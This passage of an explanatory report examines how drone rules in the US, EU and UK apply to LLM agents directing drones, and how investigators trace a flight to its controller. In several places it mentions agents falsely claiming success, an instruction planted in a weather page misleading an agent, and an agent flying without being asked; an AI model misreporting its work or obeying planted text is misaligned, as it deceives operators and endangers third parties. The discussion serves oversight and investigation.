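This is about 1 per cent for five drones and about 20 per cent for 25, the most a surveying permit would allow. The coordinator of the larger fleet would therefore have to leave one drone waiting about a fifth of the time.

The calculation is too optimistic for drones that share an LLM, because their problems would not be independent. If the model misread a weather report or lost its connection, all five drones could need help at once. The autopilot's own failsafes offer better protection because they work without the model or the coordinator.

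### Traffic services

Part 108 would rely on companies called automated data service providers, rather than on coordinators, to keep drones apart. Another proposed rule, Part 146, would cover these companies. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* lists strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring as two of their main services. Strategic deconfliction compares planned flights before take-off. If two drones are due to cross the same block of air at 10:05, one of them has to change its time, height or route. Conformance monitoring checks whether a drone in flight is keeping to its plan.

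Conformance monitoring could be a useful check on an AI agent because it compares where the drone is with where it should be, and doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. It could have exposed some of the false reports of success in the DroneServer trials. But operators could act as their own service provider. If the same agent filed the plans, flew the drones and managed the monitoring, an error or a deliberate change in the plan might go unnoticed. Having a separate company do the monitoring would be a stronger safeguard.

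Neither service would check the purpose of a flight, so a plan to hover over a neighbour's garden for ten minutes would pass if nobody else wanted to use that airspace.

### Security vetting and cybersecurity

The TSA would vet certain staff, including operations supervisors and flight coordinators. Commercial UAV News quotes the proposal as recommending "up to a Level 3 security threat assessment" for them. The proposal does not define the levels. Crowell & Moring's *Securing the Skies* suggests they could follow an earlier government scheme, in which Level 1 is a search of watchlists, Level 2 adds an immigration check and Level 3 adds a criminal history check.

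An AI agent has no criminal record or immigration status, so the TSA would learn nothing about it from these checks. The checks would cover the coordinator who can stop the agent and anyone with unescorted access to the drones. They might not cover an engineer at another company who writes the agent's instructions, although that engineer could influence where the drones go more than the person who loads them does.

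The cybersecurity duties are more relevant to the agent. Operators would have to protect their systems against unauthorised access and report serious incidents to the FAA. According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, the report would be due within 96 hours of the incident, regardless of when the operator discovered it. It would describe the incident, the weakness that led to the loss of control or unauthorised access, and the operator's response.

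That deadline could be hard to meet with an AI agent. Suppose a planted instruction misleads an agent at noon on Monday, and the drone takes pictures of the wrong building. If the operator doesn't look through the records until the following Monday, the report will be three days late. The operator also might not have to report this at all. Nobody stole a password, and the autopilot obeyed every command it received, so the operator could argue that it never lost control. The final rule could remove the doubt by naming prompt injection as a reportable incident.

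Operators would also have to keep records of their flights, maintenance and training. These records would show that a drone flew over a field at 10:05, but not who or what chose the field. Operators would therefore be wise to keep the agent's instructions and action log with them, even if the law did not require it. Part 108 drones would also have to broadcast Remote ID, which identifies the aircraft but not the software directing it.

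### Who gives way?

The most disputed part of the proposal is about crewed aircraft. Drones must give way to them today. Under Part 108, a drone would have priority unless one of four exceptions applied, as Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) sets out. The drone would have to give way if the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position electronically
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busy airports
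- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind

Aircraft that broadcast their position usually use ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends it about once a second. The law does not require ADS-B Out everywhere, and many aircraft flying low over the countryside do not have it. The FAA would also accept approved "electronic conspicuity" devices, which could be cheaper and portable.

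Electronic visibility matters because it gives a drone more time to avoid other aircraft. Suppose a crop-spraying plane at 60 metres a second meets a drone flying towards it at 15, so that the gap closes at 75 metres a second. The drone has 67 seconds to move if its system picks up the plane's signal five kilometres away, but less than seven if a camera first spots the plane at 500 metres. The slowest LLM in the main DroneServer comparison would use about half of the shorter time on one decision and the command that followed, so faster software has to handle avoiding other aircraft.

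The case for the change is that a drone cannot yield to an aircraft it cannot detect, and equipment that detects aircraft that don't broadcast their position adds cost and weight. Giving drones priority would also encourage pilots to buy a transmitter. But pilots without one would have to avoid small drones, which are very hard to see from a moving cockpit. A right-of-way rule is of little use if neither the pilot nor the drone has detected the other.

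Crop-spraying pilots work at the heights where these drones would fly. Their trade association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (NAAA, 2025) argues that many of the proposed provisions severely endanger low-flying crewed aircraft. Other critics told the FAA that priority rules that changed from place to place would confuse everyone. Even DroneUp, a drone company, opposes giving drones priority over unequipped aircraft in uncontrolled airspace. It wants every crewed aircraft to carry an electronic device instead, which would address the collision risk more directly but at a cost to aircraft owners.

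The proposal drew 1,025,014 comments, according to the official record, FAA (2025). More than half of those from the original comment period addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. In January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on right of way, including how soon portable devices could reach the market and whether they should alert the pilot. A week later, GAO's report found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones will communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. If the final rule keeps the change, its safety will depend heavily on how many pilots buy a device before the drones start flying.

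### Five drones over a farm

The owner of a wheat farm two miles on each side, about 1,036 hectares, might want an LLM to direct five small drones looking for disease. If each drone photographs a strip 60 metres wide at 10 metres a second, it covers about 86 hectares in a 24-minute flight. The farm needs at least 12 flights, or three rounds with five drones, not counting turns and the trips out and back.

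Under Part 107, without a waiver, she needs five certified pilots to fly all five drones at once. She must register the drones, but she probably doesn't need airspace authorisation, because most farmland lies under uncontrolled airspace. The LLM can plan every flight, but each pilot must be able to see their own drone throughout and override the model. If a drone is visible from 500 metres away, a pilot standing in one place can cover about 79 hectares, so the team needs at least 14 positions to cover the farm. She might do better to fly one drone herself, even if that takes all day.

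She could apply for waivers to supervise all five drones alone and out of her sight. Her application would have to explain how the drones would avoid a spraying plane and what would happen if the model failed. A third of the nine scored trials by Ramos Silva and Burke succeeded. If each LLM-supervised survey had the same chance of success and the flights were independent, all five would succeed about once in 243 attempts. The sample is small and mixes several models, but the low success rate is a good reason to let the LLM choose which fields to inspect and have ordinary software fly the routes.

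Part 108 would suit that arrangement. The farm would probably need a surveying permit, because the drones only take pictures, and five drones are well within that permit's limit of 25. The farm would also need accepted aircraft, an approved flight area, a traffic service, and a vetted supervisor and coordinator, neither of whom would need a pilot's certificate. One coordinator might watch all five drones from the farmhouse while the LLM requested flights.

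Suppose the LLM traces the disease to the farm next door and sends a drone there. Under Part 107, the pilot watching the drone would see it cross the fence and could call it back. Under Part 108, the flight would break the rule if the approved area ended at the fence, and a geofence could have prevented it. But if the farmer had requested a larger area to allow for future work, the flight could meet every aviation requirement even though she never asked for the flight itself. Her coordinator could still refuse the flight request if the software showed it in time and the coordinator knew where her land ended.

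The neighbour may also have hired a spraying plane that morning. If the plane has no transmitter, the drones must keep out of its way under Part 107, but under the proposal its pilot would have to give way to them. The pilot would have to look for five drones, each perhaps half a metre across, while flying a few metres above the crop.

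## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China regulate autonomous drones?

European Union law allows some drones to fly with no human able to intervene, but only after more scrutiny than an ordinary flight. In both the EU and the UK, a flight is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, however advanced the software is. EU drone law has no specific rule for an AI agent that chooses a drone's task. This comparison is incomplete because the UK's plans for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and all of China's rules still need to be confirmed from official texts.

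### Three categories of flight

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* is the EU's main law on flying drones. It has applied since 31 December 2020 and divides flights into three categories by risk.

| Category | Flights it covers | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Drones under 25 kg, kept in the pilot's sight, within 120 metres of the ground and away from crowds | No approval, though many operators must register |
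| Specific | Flights that break one of the open category's limits | An authorisation, a declaration, or a certificate that lets a company approve its own flights |
| Certified | The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers | A certified drone, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed pilot |

A farmer who photographs her own wheat with a small drone would normally be in the open category, which forbids dropping any material. If her AI agent found a diseased patch and decided to send the drone back to spray it, the second flight would probably fall outside that category and need approval, even at the same height over the same field.

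The rules also restrict flying near people. Drones under 250 grams may fly over bystanders but never over crowds, while the heaviest drones in the open category must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. An agent that used a large drone to follow the disease towards a neighbour's house could break this rule before the drone reached the fence.

In the EU, operators register themselves and put the same number on all their drones, whereas in the United States the owner registers each drone. Operators in the open category must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy, or carries a sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is legally a toy. A drone just under 250 grams would have to fly at about 25 metres a second to reach 80 joules, so for most small drones the camera triggers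 registration.

An AI agent cannot register as an operator. The regulation requires registers to hold details such as the operator's name and address, but does not require them to hold any information about the software that directs the drones.

### When a drone counts as autonomous

The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". In *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a short answer for the public, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead describes an autonomous drone as one that uses AI to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. EASA contrasts this with an automatic drone, which follows a route fixed before take-off and needs a pilot for anything unexpected.

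The regulation and EASA's description can classify the same drone differently. A drone with no AI that follows a stored route with its radio link switched off is autonomous under the regulation but not by EASA's description. A drone that gets every destination from an LLM is not autonomous under the regulation if a pilot has a working "land" button. The real flights by Ramos Silva and Burke, with a safety pilot holding a radio controller, would not have counted as autonomous either. The regulation's definition prevails because it is the binding text.

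The legal test is practical because an inspector can check for a link and an override without judging how intelligent the software is. But it sets no time limit for intervening, and a pilot who can intervene may see no reason to. For example, if an agent flies a drone smoothly to the wrong building, the pilot's screen may show nothing unusual.

EASA states that autonomous drones are not allowed in the open category, because they need more checking than that category provides. The restriction follows from the duties of the operator and the remote pilot, as the regulation's list of conditions for the category does not mention autonomy. The operator must name a remote pilot for each flight, and the pilot must be able to maintain control unless the link is lost. The pilot must also break off the flight if it endangers anyone.

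The open category does allow a "follow-me" mode, in which a drone follows its remote pilot from up to 50 metres away and the pilot need not keep it in sight. This exception applies only when a drone follows its own pilot, so it would not cover the person-following programs in Project Pilot.

In the specific category, an operator can run an autonomous flight without naming a pilot, but must make sure the pilot's usual tasks are properly allocated. These include checking for airspace restrictions, avoiding crewed aircraft and staying away from emergency services at work. The European Commission's text does not require every task to go to a human, so an operator could plausibly give collision avoidance to software. It would be harder to have the models in the DroneServer trials spot a fire crew on the road below, because they received no camera images.

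### How an operator gets approval

If the farmer wanted an LLM to direct drones beyond her sight, with nobody able to intervene, she would need to operate in the specific category. The main route is to apply to the national aviation authority with a risk assessment.

She begins by describing what the drones will do, where they will fly and what staff and equipment she will use. This is awkward for an AI agent, which is attractive mainly because nobody has to specify its tasks in advance. An authority can assess a task like "Photograph wheat inside this boundary, below 100 metres", but "Investigate crop disease" is hard to assess because it could take a drone almost anywhere.

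Her assessment must propose a level of safety equivalent to crewed aviation. She then works out the risk before any precautions. The risk to people on the ground depends on the drone's size, the number of people below, and whether a pilot can see the drone. The risk in the air depends on the airspace and the other traffic in it. An empty wheat field keeps the ground risk low, but a neighbour's crop-spraying plane raises the air risk.

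Next she proposes precautions, such as restricting the area or hours, keeping people out of the field, or using a drone designed to fail safely. She has to judge how robust each one is, meaning how much safety it adds and how much evidence there is that it works. DroneServer's geofence, for example, adds a lot of safety, but the only evidence for it comes from its designers, so an authority could reasonably want an independent test.

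The authority then evaluates the assessment and either grants an authorisation or refuses and gives reasons. The assessment must take account of the purpose of the flight, so the authority learns what the drone is for, but it considers the purpose mainly as a source of risk. The farmer must separately confirm that the operation complies with other laws, including those on privacy and data protection.

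An authorisation sets out the permitted places, the limits and the precautions, and the operator must apply again before making a significant change. The regulation does not specify whether replacing one LLM with another counts as significant. It should specify this, given how much the eleven models' results differed on the same missions in the DroneServer trials.

Operators often use a method called the specific operations risk assessment (SORA) for the assessment, which assigns the flight a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III*, drones at SAIL III operate under a system of declarations, while at SAIL IV the designer must obtain a design verification report. The SAIL therefore partly determines whether anyone outside the company examines the drone's design.

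An approved operator must protect the system against unauthorised access and keep flight records for at least three years. The drone must be designed so that a possible failure will not take it out of its permitted area or kill anyone. It is unclear whether a bad instruction from an LLM counts as a "failure", since the autopilot would be working correctly. A cautious operator could assume that it does.

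### Declarations and self-approval

For some flights in the specific category, the operator only has to declare that it will follow a standard scenario, a set of precautions written into the regulation. The operator may start once the authority has checked that the declaration is complete and confirmed receipt. The authority does not assess the risk of each operation beforehand.

The first of these scenarios, STS-01, covers flights within the pilot's sight over an area where the operator controls who is present. The pilot must be able to maintain control and may fly only one drone at a time, so a fleet with no human able to intervene could not fly under this scenario.

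STS-01 surrounds the planned flight area with a contingency area at least ten metres wide, then a further strip to protect people if the drone leaves both. For a drone of up to 10 kg flying as high as 120 metres, that outer strip must be at least 25 metres wide. The drone must fly at less than 5 metres a second. At that speed, if air resistance is negligible, a drone that loses power at 120 metres travels sideways by:

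$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = 5\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 120}{9.8}} \approx 25\ \text{m}$$

The strip is therefore about the right width for a light drone that simply falls. The contingency area leaves little time to correct a mistake before that point, because a drone at maximum speed crosses ten metres in two seconds. The slowest LLM in the main DroneServer comparison could not be relied on to turn the drone round in that time, so the pilot or faster software would have to do it.

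A company with many different flights can apply for a light UAS operator certificate (LUC). A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone together with the equipment that controls it. The certificate can let the company approve its own flights without submitting a declaration or applying for an authorisation. The company must still assess the risks of flights that do not qualify for a declaration. To get the certificate, it needs a safety management system, an accountable manager and independent compliance monitoring.

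An LUC would suit an AI agent that proposes new tasks every day, because the company would not have to wait for the authority to approve each one. But the authority, which is independent of the company, would also lose the chance to refuse a task. The application must name the person responsible for authorising flights. That person could end up approving dozens of the agent's proposals a day while working for an employer who would prefer quick answers.

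### Restricted zones and shared airspace

National governments can also create zones that ban or restrict drones to protect safety, security, privacy or the environment. They must publish these zones in a common digital format, which an agent could read before planning a flight. Many drones in the open category need a "geo-awareness" function that uses this data to warn the pilot of a likely breach. The legal definition requires only a warning, so if the pilot is not paying attention, the function gives less protection than a geofence, which stops the drone automatically.

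For a flight in controlled airspace, the authority must check that the operator has a procedure for coordinating with the airspace service provider. The EU also has a framework called U-space for managing drone traffic. EASA lists the U-space regulation among those its AI work may affect, so future AI requirements could apply to the traffic services as well as the aircraft.

### How the AI Act reaches drones

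The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These requirements address problems such as unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, all of which would matter in a drone. But in aviation, they take effect through aviation law rather than through a separate approval process.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* reproduces the provision that makes this link. When the European Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. A safety component is, broadly, a part that performs a safety function or could endanger people if it failed. EU drone rules fall under the same basic aviation law.

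In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Omnibus. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the law also adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. The recitals, published on the EU's law website, EUR-Lex, call this a technical correction that will not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to write the high-risk AI requirements into the machinery rules, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The new aviation paragraphs set no deadline for new rules. They only require the Commission to consider the requirements when it next makes the relevant rules.

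The duty has been in force since 27 July 2026, but it falls on the Commission and does not oblige a drone operator to test an LLM. Even after the Commission writes new rules, an operator may argue that an agent is not a safety component if separate software keeps the drone within its limits. A mistake by the agent would then send the drone to the wrong field without making it crash. That argument is reasonable about collisions, but it would leave the agent's choice of field outside the AI requirements.

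### What EASA proposes for trustworthy AI

EASA has begun writing the detailed requirements. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA's consultation page, the specifications respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and could later extend to other parts of aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the consultation lasted three months and was the first part of a two-stage proposal. It covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

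EASA (2026) set out the wider approach in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It divides AI into four levels, according to the role left to a person:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Possible example on a farm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision | Sorts old photographs by date and field |
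| 1 | Helps a person understand information or decide | Suggests which field to inspect |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts under human oversight | Sends a drone while a pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Chooses and runs the inspections by itself |

The examples are illustrative and do not come from EASA. These levels differ from the legal definition of autonomous operation. If a level 3 agent ran a fleet and a pilot could override it but normally did not, the flights would not be autonomous under the drone regulation.

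EASA wants evidence that an AI system performs its intended function reliably within stated limits. It expects developers to test unusual conditions, control the quality of their data and watch for problems after the system enters service. It says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and expects people to have a realistic role, with training and a way to override the system.

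A general-purpose LLM fits this scheme poorly. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they selected and labelled their data, because a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on how its developers trained it. A farmer who rents an LLM from a technology company could not answer that question. She also might not know when the company updates the model, and EASA notes that updates can change a system's behaviour. She could at least test the exact version she uses and stop flights when it changes.

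EASA may offer a partial solution to this problem. It suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations might not need qualification (a formal check of the tool itself) if something else fully and independently verifies their output. An LLM could therefore plan a survey route, and ordinary software could check it against the field boundary, height limit and battery capacity, without the operator having to explain how the model chose the route.

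This approach works well for a route, which a program can compare with fixed limits. But like the traffic services proposed in the United States, it would not check whether the flight has a purpose the farmer would want.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published the latest version of its AI guidance, *Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03*, on 3 June 2026, and its conference paper still describes the specifications as a proposal. EASA's programme for a September 2026 event listed LLMs among the emerging technologies for discussion. For now, EU authorities have to assess applications for LLM-directed flights mainly under the ordinary drone rules.

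### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the drone regulation, including the open, specific and certified categories. Parliament and ministers can now amend it independently of the EU. The UK version still defines autonomous operation in the same words as the EU's, but the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) does some of the jobs that EU law gives to member states.

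The CAA's guidance is more precise than EASA's public answer about what the definition excludes. *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* explains that a drone is not operating autonomously just because it returns home by itself after losing its link. The CAA treats this return as a pre-programmed emergency procedure. Otherwise, an ordinary failsafe could turn a routine flight into an autonomous one.

The guidance also distinguishes autonomous operation from automatic operation, in which a drone follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot can still intervene. A flight in which an LLM chooses a new destination midway fits neither description well. It is not autonomous, because the pilot can intervene, but nobody programmed the destination beforehand. Under the legal definition, the flight would probably count as one with a pilot in control.

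A British operator therefore has much the same incentive as one in the EU to keep a working override, because a drone that has one avoids the label "autonomous" even if an AI agent makes nearly all the decisions. The EU adopted the AI Act after the UK had left, so the Act did not become part of the UK's inherited drone law, and its link to aviation rules does not fill this gap.

### The three systems compared

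| System | Must a human be able to intervene? | Who approves the flight? | Does any rule concern the AI that chooses the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes in the open category, but not always in the specific or certified categories | Nobody in advance in the open category; in the specific category, usually the national authority or a company with an LUC, though some flights need only a declaration | No specific rule is in force. The risk assessment covers the flight's purpose, and EASA's proposals mainly concern whether AI is safe and reliable |
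| United Kingdom | If the pilot cannot intervene, the flight counts as autonomous, as in the EU | The CAA, for flights that need its authorisation | The CAA's guidance on autonomous operation concerns the pilot's ability to intervene, not who or what chose the task |
| China | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

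## Can investigators find out who or what is directing a drone?

Investigators can often trace a drone to its registered owner, but they cannot tell from its signal whether a person or an AI agent chose where it went. Most drones in the United States have to broadcast Remote ID, which gives an identifier, the drone's position and the position of its control station or take-off point. The FAA describes it as a "digital license plate", according to GAO's *Drones* (2024), but the registered owner may not have been controlling the drone. To find out whether an AI system was directing it, investigators need software logs and account records, which belong to the operator and often to several other companies.

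### What the signal contains

In the US, Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations requires a drone with built-in Remote ID to broadcast its identity, position, altitude and velocity, the position and altitude of its control station, the time, and whether it is in an emergency. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, the identity can be the manufacturer's serial number or a session ID. A session ID is temporary, which makes it harder for a stranger to recognise the same drone later.

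The owner of an older drone can attach a broadcast module instead. The module sends its own serial number and the take-off point, according to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. Police can therefore use the signal to find where the drone took off, even if the pilot has since driven away. A third option is to fly without a broadcast inside an area the FAA has recognised for that purpose.

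Drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less need Remote ID only if they fly under rules that require registration. Rupprecht Law's *Remote Identification* notes that many people overlook that Part 107, the rule for most commercial flights, requires registration at any weight. A farmer who checks her crops with a 200-gram drone therefore needs Remote ID, but a hobbyist flying the same model for fun does not. Most operators have had to comply since September 2023, and those who could not meet that date had until March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

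The signal normally uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so most phones can pick it up with a suitable app. The broadcast is open to anyone, as the FAA (2021) explains in its privacy assessment of the rule. It is also brief and local. If a phone can receive the signal from 500 metres away, a drone that passes directly overhead at 15 metres a second stays in range for:

$$t = \frac{2 \times 500}{15} \approx 67\ \text{seconds}$$

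A police officer who arrives ten minutes after a complaint will have no Remote ID data unless the drone is still there or someone recorded its signal. The FAA originally proposed that drones also report their position over the internet, but dropped that requirement from the final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Many drone users welcomed the change, which DroneXL calls a big win for them, but it means investigators have no central record of where every drone has been.

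### From a serial number to a name

Owners have to give the FAA the serial number of each registered drone or module, and only authorised users can search those records. A neighbour who reads a drone's serial number on her phone therefore cannot use it to look up the owner.

For some years, most police officers could not search drone registration records. In late 2024, when people were reporting mysterious drones across the north-eastern United States, local police still had no direct access to the data, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*. The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted for its June 2024 report knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. GAO's *Drones Take Flight So Do Concerns About Safety* notes that finding the operator is one of the hardest parts of responding to a drone.

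Access has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface called DiSCVR, which lets authorised users retrieve a drone's registration, its compliance status and any flight authorisation. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it under an agreement. The Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access, so its investigators presumably have to ask another agency. In March 2026 the FAA also showed state and local police an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby.

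GAO now counts its recommendations on police support and the FAA interface as carried out. The evidence for the first was a set of conference slides, which shows that the tool exists and that some officers have seen it, but not that a typical police force can use it when needed. DHS has been developing its own application for police and expected to finish by the end of August 2025. GAO asked about its progress in January 2026 and had received no answer when it last updated its page. GAO studied what police could do with the signal, so it did not measure how many drones transmit one.

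Even a successful search may lead to the wrong person, because the registered owner may have sold or lent the drone, or had it stolen. Part 107 operators currently need a separate module for each drone, but the FAA has proposed letting them move one module between all their drones, as hobbyists already can. The module's serial number would then identify the owner but not which of their drones flew. Operators of drones registered abroad must file a notice of identification, keep it accurate and have the confirmation at the control station, according to the FAA (2023).

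EU operators put the same registration number on all their drones, so someone who reads the number on a crashed drone can find out who was responsible for its flights.

### Where is the control station if nobody is at the controls?

Part 89 is written on the assumption that a person is steering the drone. The position broadcast for the control station must correspond to "the location of the person manipulating the flight controls", in the wording reproduced by CustomsMobile. If the farmer watches from the edge of her field with a laptop while an LLM in a distant data centre picks the route, the signal should give the laptop's position. This helps police find the person who can land the drone, but they could not tell from the signal whether she or the LLM chose the route.

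The position is less helpful when the drone is kept in a dock and its supervisor works in an office 300 kilometres away. An officer can't walk there, though the address may lead to the company. If an AI agent launches the drone from a cloud server with nobody watching, the rule's wording no longer fits, since there may be no person manipulating the controls. Reporting the server's position would direct police to a data centre that thousands of unrelated customers may share.

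Such flights could become more common under the proposed Part 108. DroneXL reports that a company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. An aircraft that the FAA accepted without that requirement could fly with no human monitoring it. The proposal would still require Remote ID, according to the FAA's fact sheet. Under Part 89 in the eCFR, the person at the controls must also land as soon as practicable if the broadcast fails. Without such a person, the autopilot would have to detect the failure and land by itself.

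Some operators want to stop broadcasting the control position. O'Neill, who works for the drone company Overhead Intelligence, asked the FAA in *Guest Blog* to remove it from Remote ID before the agency published Part 108. A pilot standing alone in a field has a good reason to agree, because any stranger with a phone can find them. For a flight directed from a server, the better replacement would be an identifier for the operator, linked to a contact who can stop the drone. Police could then call that contact instead of going to the server's location.

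### A false signal can point to the wrong drone

Remote ID's more basic weakness is that a receiver cannot check who sent the message. According to the survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), the standard has no cryptographic protection, so someone can broadcast false information. In an investigation, a false signal could make an innocent owner a suspect or give a real drone another drone's identity. Investigators therefore need a second piece of evidence, such as a photograph or the drone's own log, before they rely on a serial number picked up by a phone.

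False Remote ID broadcasts also create a safety problem. Many small drones have no sensors that can reliably detect nearby aircraft, so designers may want them to use Remote ID to avoid one another. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that false broadcasts could then bring drones too close together.

Digital signatures would solve much of this, but they take computing power and make the messages longer. *TBRD* (2025) proposes a cheaper method based on an existing scheme called TESLA, in which the drone reveals each secret key shortly after using it. Before take-off, the drone's equipment generates a random final key and runs it repeatedly through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse:

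$$K_{i-1} = H(K_i)$$

This produces a chain of keys ending in *K*₀, which a traffic service gives to observers. During the flight, the drone uses the keys in the reverse of the order in which it made them. In simplified form, it calculates a short code from message *i* and *K*ᵢ, attaches the code to the message, and reveals *K*ᵢ a little later. A phone that has stored the message can then recalculate the code, and can hash the key *i* times to check that the result is *K*₀. A forger can't use the revealed key to send new messages, because receivers reject messages that use a key the drone has already revealed.

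The design cut the time needed to authenticate a message from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds and added half as much data as digital signatures do. The slower method can't keep up with a drone that broadcasts once a second, while the faster one uses about 1 per cent of the available time. The researchers built the system on Android devices with secure hardware and tested its effect on collision avoidance in a simulated swarm of four drones. These results are reasonable evidence that the computing load is manageable, but a national system would also need someone to issue and distribute keys for every flight.

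Authentication would confirm that a message came from the equipment registered for that flight, but it would not show what was controlling the equipment. If an attacker took over a farmer's AI agent and used it to fly her drone, every message would still pass the check because it would be authenticated with her keys.

### Following the trail to an AI agent

To trace a drone to the person or organisation directing it, an investigator has to answer a series of questions, usually with records from different sources.

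| Question | Useful record | Who is likely to hold it | Why the trail may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft was it? | Remote ID signal, or the serial number on a recovered drone | Anyone who recorded the signal, or the police | Nobody recorded the signal, or it was false |
| Who registered it? | Registration details | The aviation authority | Someone other than the owner was using it |
| What software sent the commands? | Logs from the autopilot and ground control station | The operator, or the drone itself | The logs show the command but not the reason for it |
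| Whose account was it? | Login and connection records | The operator, cloud company or phone network | Someone had stolen the login, or the records are abroad |
| Which agent acted, and on what instructions? | The conversation and the functions the model called | Whoever ran the host program, and perhaps the AI company | Nobody kept the conversation, or the model ran on a private computer |
| Whose aim did it serve? | Messages, contracts and payments | The user, a customer or a bank | Nobody had asked for the flight |

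Investigators who start with the aircraft could get stuck at any of the six questions. If they had a 90 per cent chance of answering each one, independently of the others, they would answer all six only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). That figure is illustrative, and investigators don't have to start with the aircraft. They might identify the customer from a payment to a survey company, then work back to the drone.

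Aviation law helps mainly with the first half of the trail. According to News/Media Alliance's *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking*, Part 108 would require operators to show their records on request to the FAA or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The FAA could also inspect drones without notice. A neighbour could do neither, and would have to persuade the FAA, the police or a court to ask for the records.

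The AI company's records may not show whether a drone was real or simulated. In the DroneServer trials described earlier, the same functions commanded both kinds of aircraft. The company that supplied the model would have seen a request to take off and a reply that the command had been accepted, but might not have known that a real drone had left the ground. The server's records would show whether one had, because the server received the aircraft's readings.

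Even complete records may leave the last question open. Suppose the farmer's drone has hovered over her neighbour's yard, and investigators have the whole conversation between her, the host program and the model. If she told the agent to photograph the yard, they will find her message. If she asked only where the crop disease was coming from, they can trace the steps that led the agent from her question to the yard. If an outsider planted an instruction in a weather page, they can find it as long as the host stored the page's text along with the model's replies. With only a log of commands, they could not tell whether the agent had followed a planted instruction or had reached the yard while working on her question.

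The hardest case is an agent that had an aim of its own. The records would show a flight that nobody asked for, but they would show the same after a plain mistake. To tell these apart, investigators could give the same model the same conversation 100 times and count how often it sends the drone over the fence. If it did so in 40 runs, and kept doing so when they removed the crop disease from the conversation, a single misreading would be a poor explanation. They would need the exact version of the model, which the company may have replaced by then. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, because the models in the DroneServer trials often wrongly claimed success.

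### What a recovered drone can reveal

A crashed or captured drone can supply several of these records at once. Serial numbers on the flight controller, motors and camera may lead investigators to the shop that sold the parts, and then to the buyer. Most autopilots log positions, commands and changes of flight mode, and the first entries can show where the flight began. If the drone used a mobile connection, it contains a SIM card, and the phone company may know who pays for it and when the drone was online.

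How much investigators can learn about an AI agent from the drone depends on where the agent was running. If the LLM was on board, the aircraft may still hold the model, its instructions and the conversation, though a hard crash or a fire could destroy them. If the model ran in the cloud, the drone will hold only the resulting commands. In MAVLink, an order to fly to a point looks the same whether a person clicked on a map or a model called a function. The timing of the commands may suggest a model, because a model takes a second or more over each decision and may repeat the same check at regular intervals, but a simple script can do that too.

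If a drone flew with AI-written software, like the one in Project Pilot, investigators could read the program and see that it searched for a particular face. They would still need the programmer's account records to find out who supplied the photograph, and whether a person or a model decided to add the search.

Investigators can learn little about who is directing a drone from common parts and free software. Anyone can download ArduPilot, so finding it on the Operation Spiderweb drones could not have shown who launched the attack. In the Latvian oil depot case, an intact onboard computer would be much better evidence of AI guidance than two drones hitting the same spot, because experts could run its software on the same images and see what it aimed at.

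When there is no aircraft to examine, investigators may never learn whether a drone was there at all. For example, an airport might close its runway because a pilot has reported a drone, even though nobody on the ground picks up a Remote ID signal. The drone may have no working transmitter or may have been too far from the receivers, or the pilot may have seen a star or another aircraft. The airport has to act on the report in any of these cases, and hours of delay can follow. Police can collect video, look for a launch site and ask phone companies about unusual connections nearby. If they find nothing, they have no grounds for blaming an AI agent, a foreign state or a careless hobbyist, and it would be a mistake to treat the lack of a culprit as a sign of sophistication.

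### A serial number for the agent

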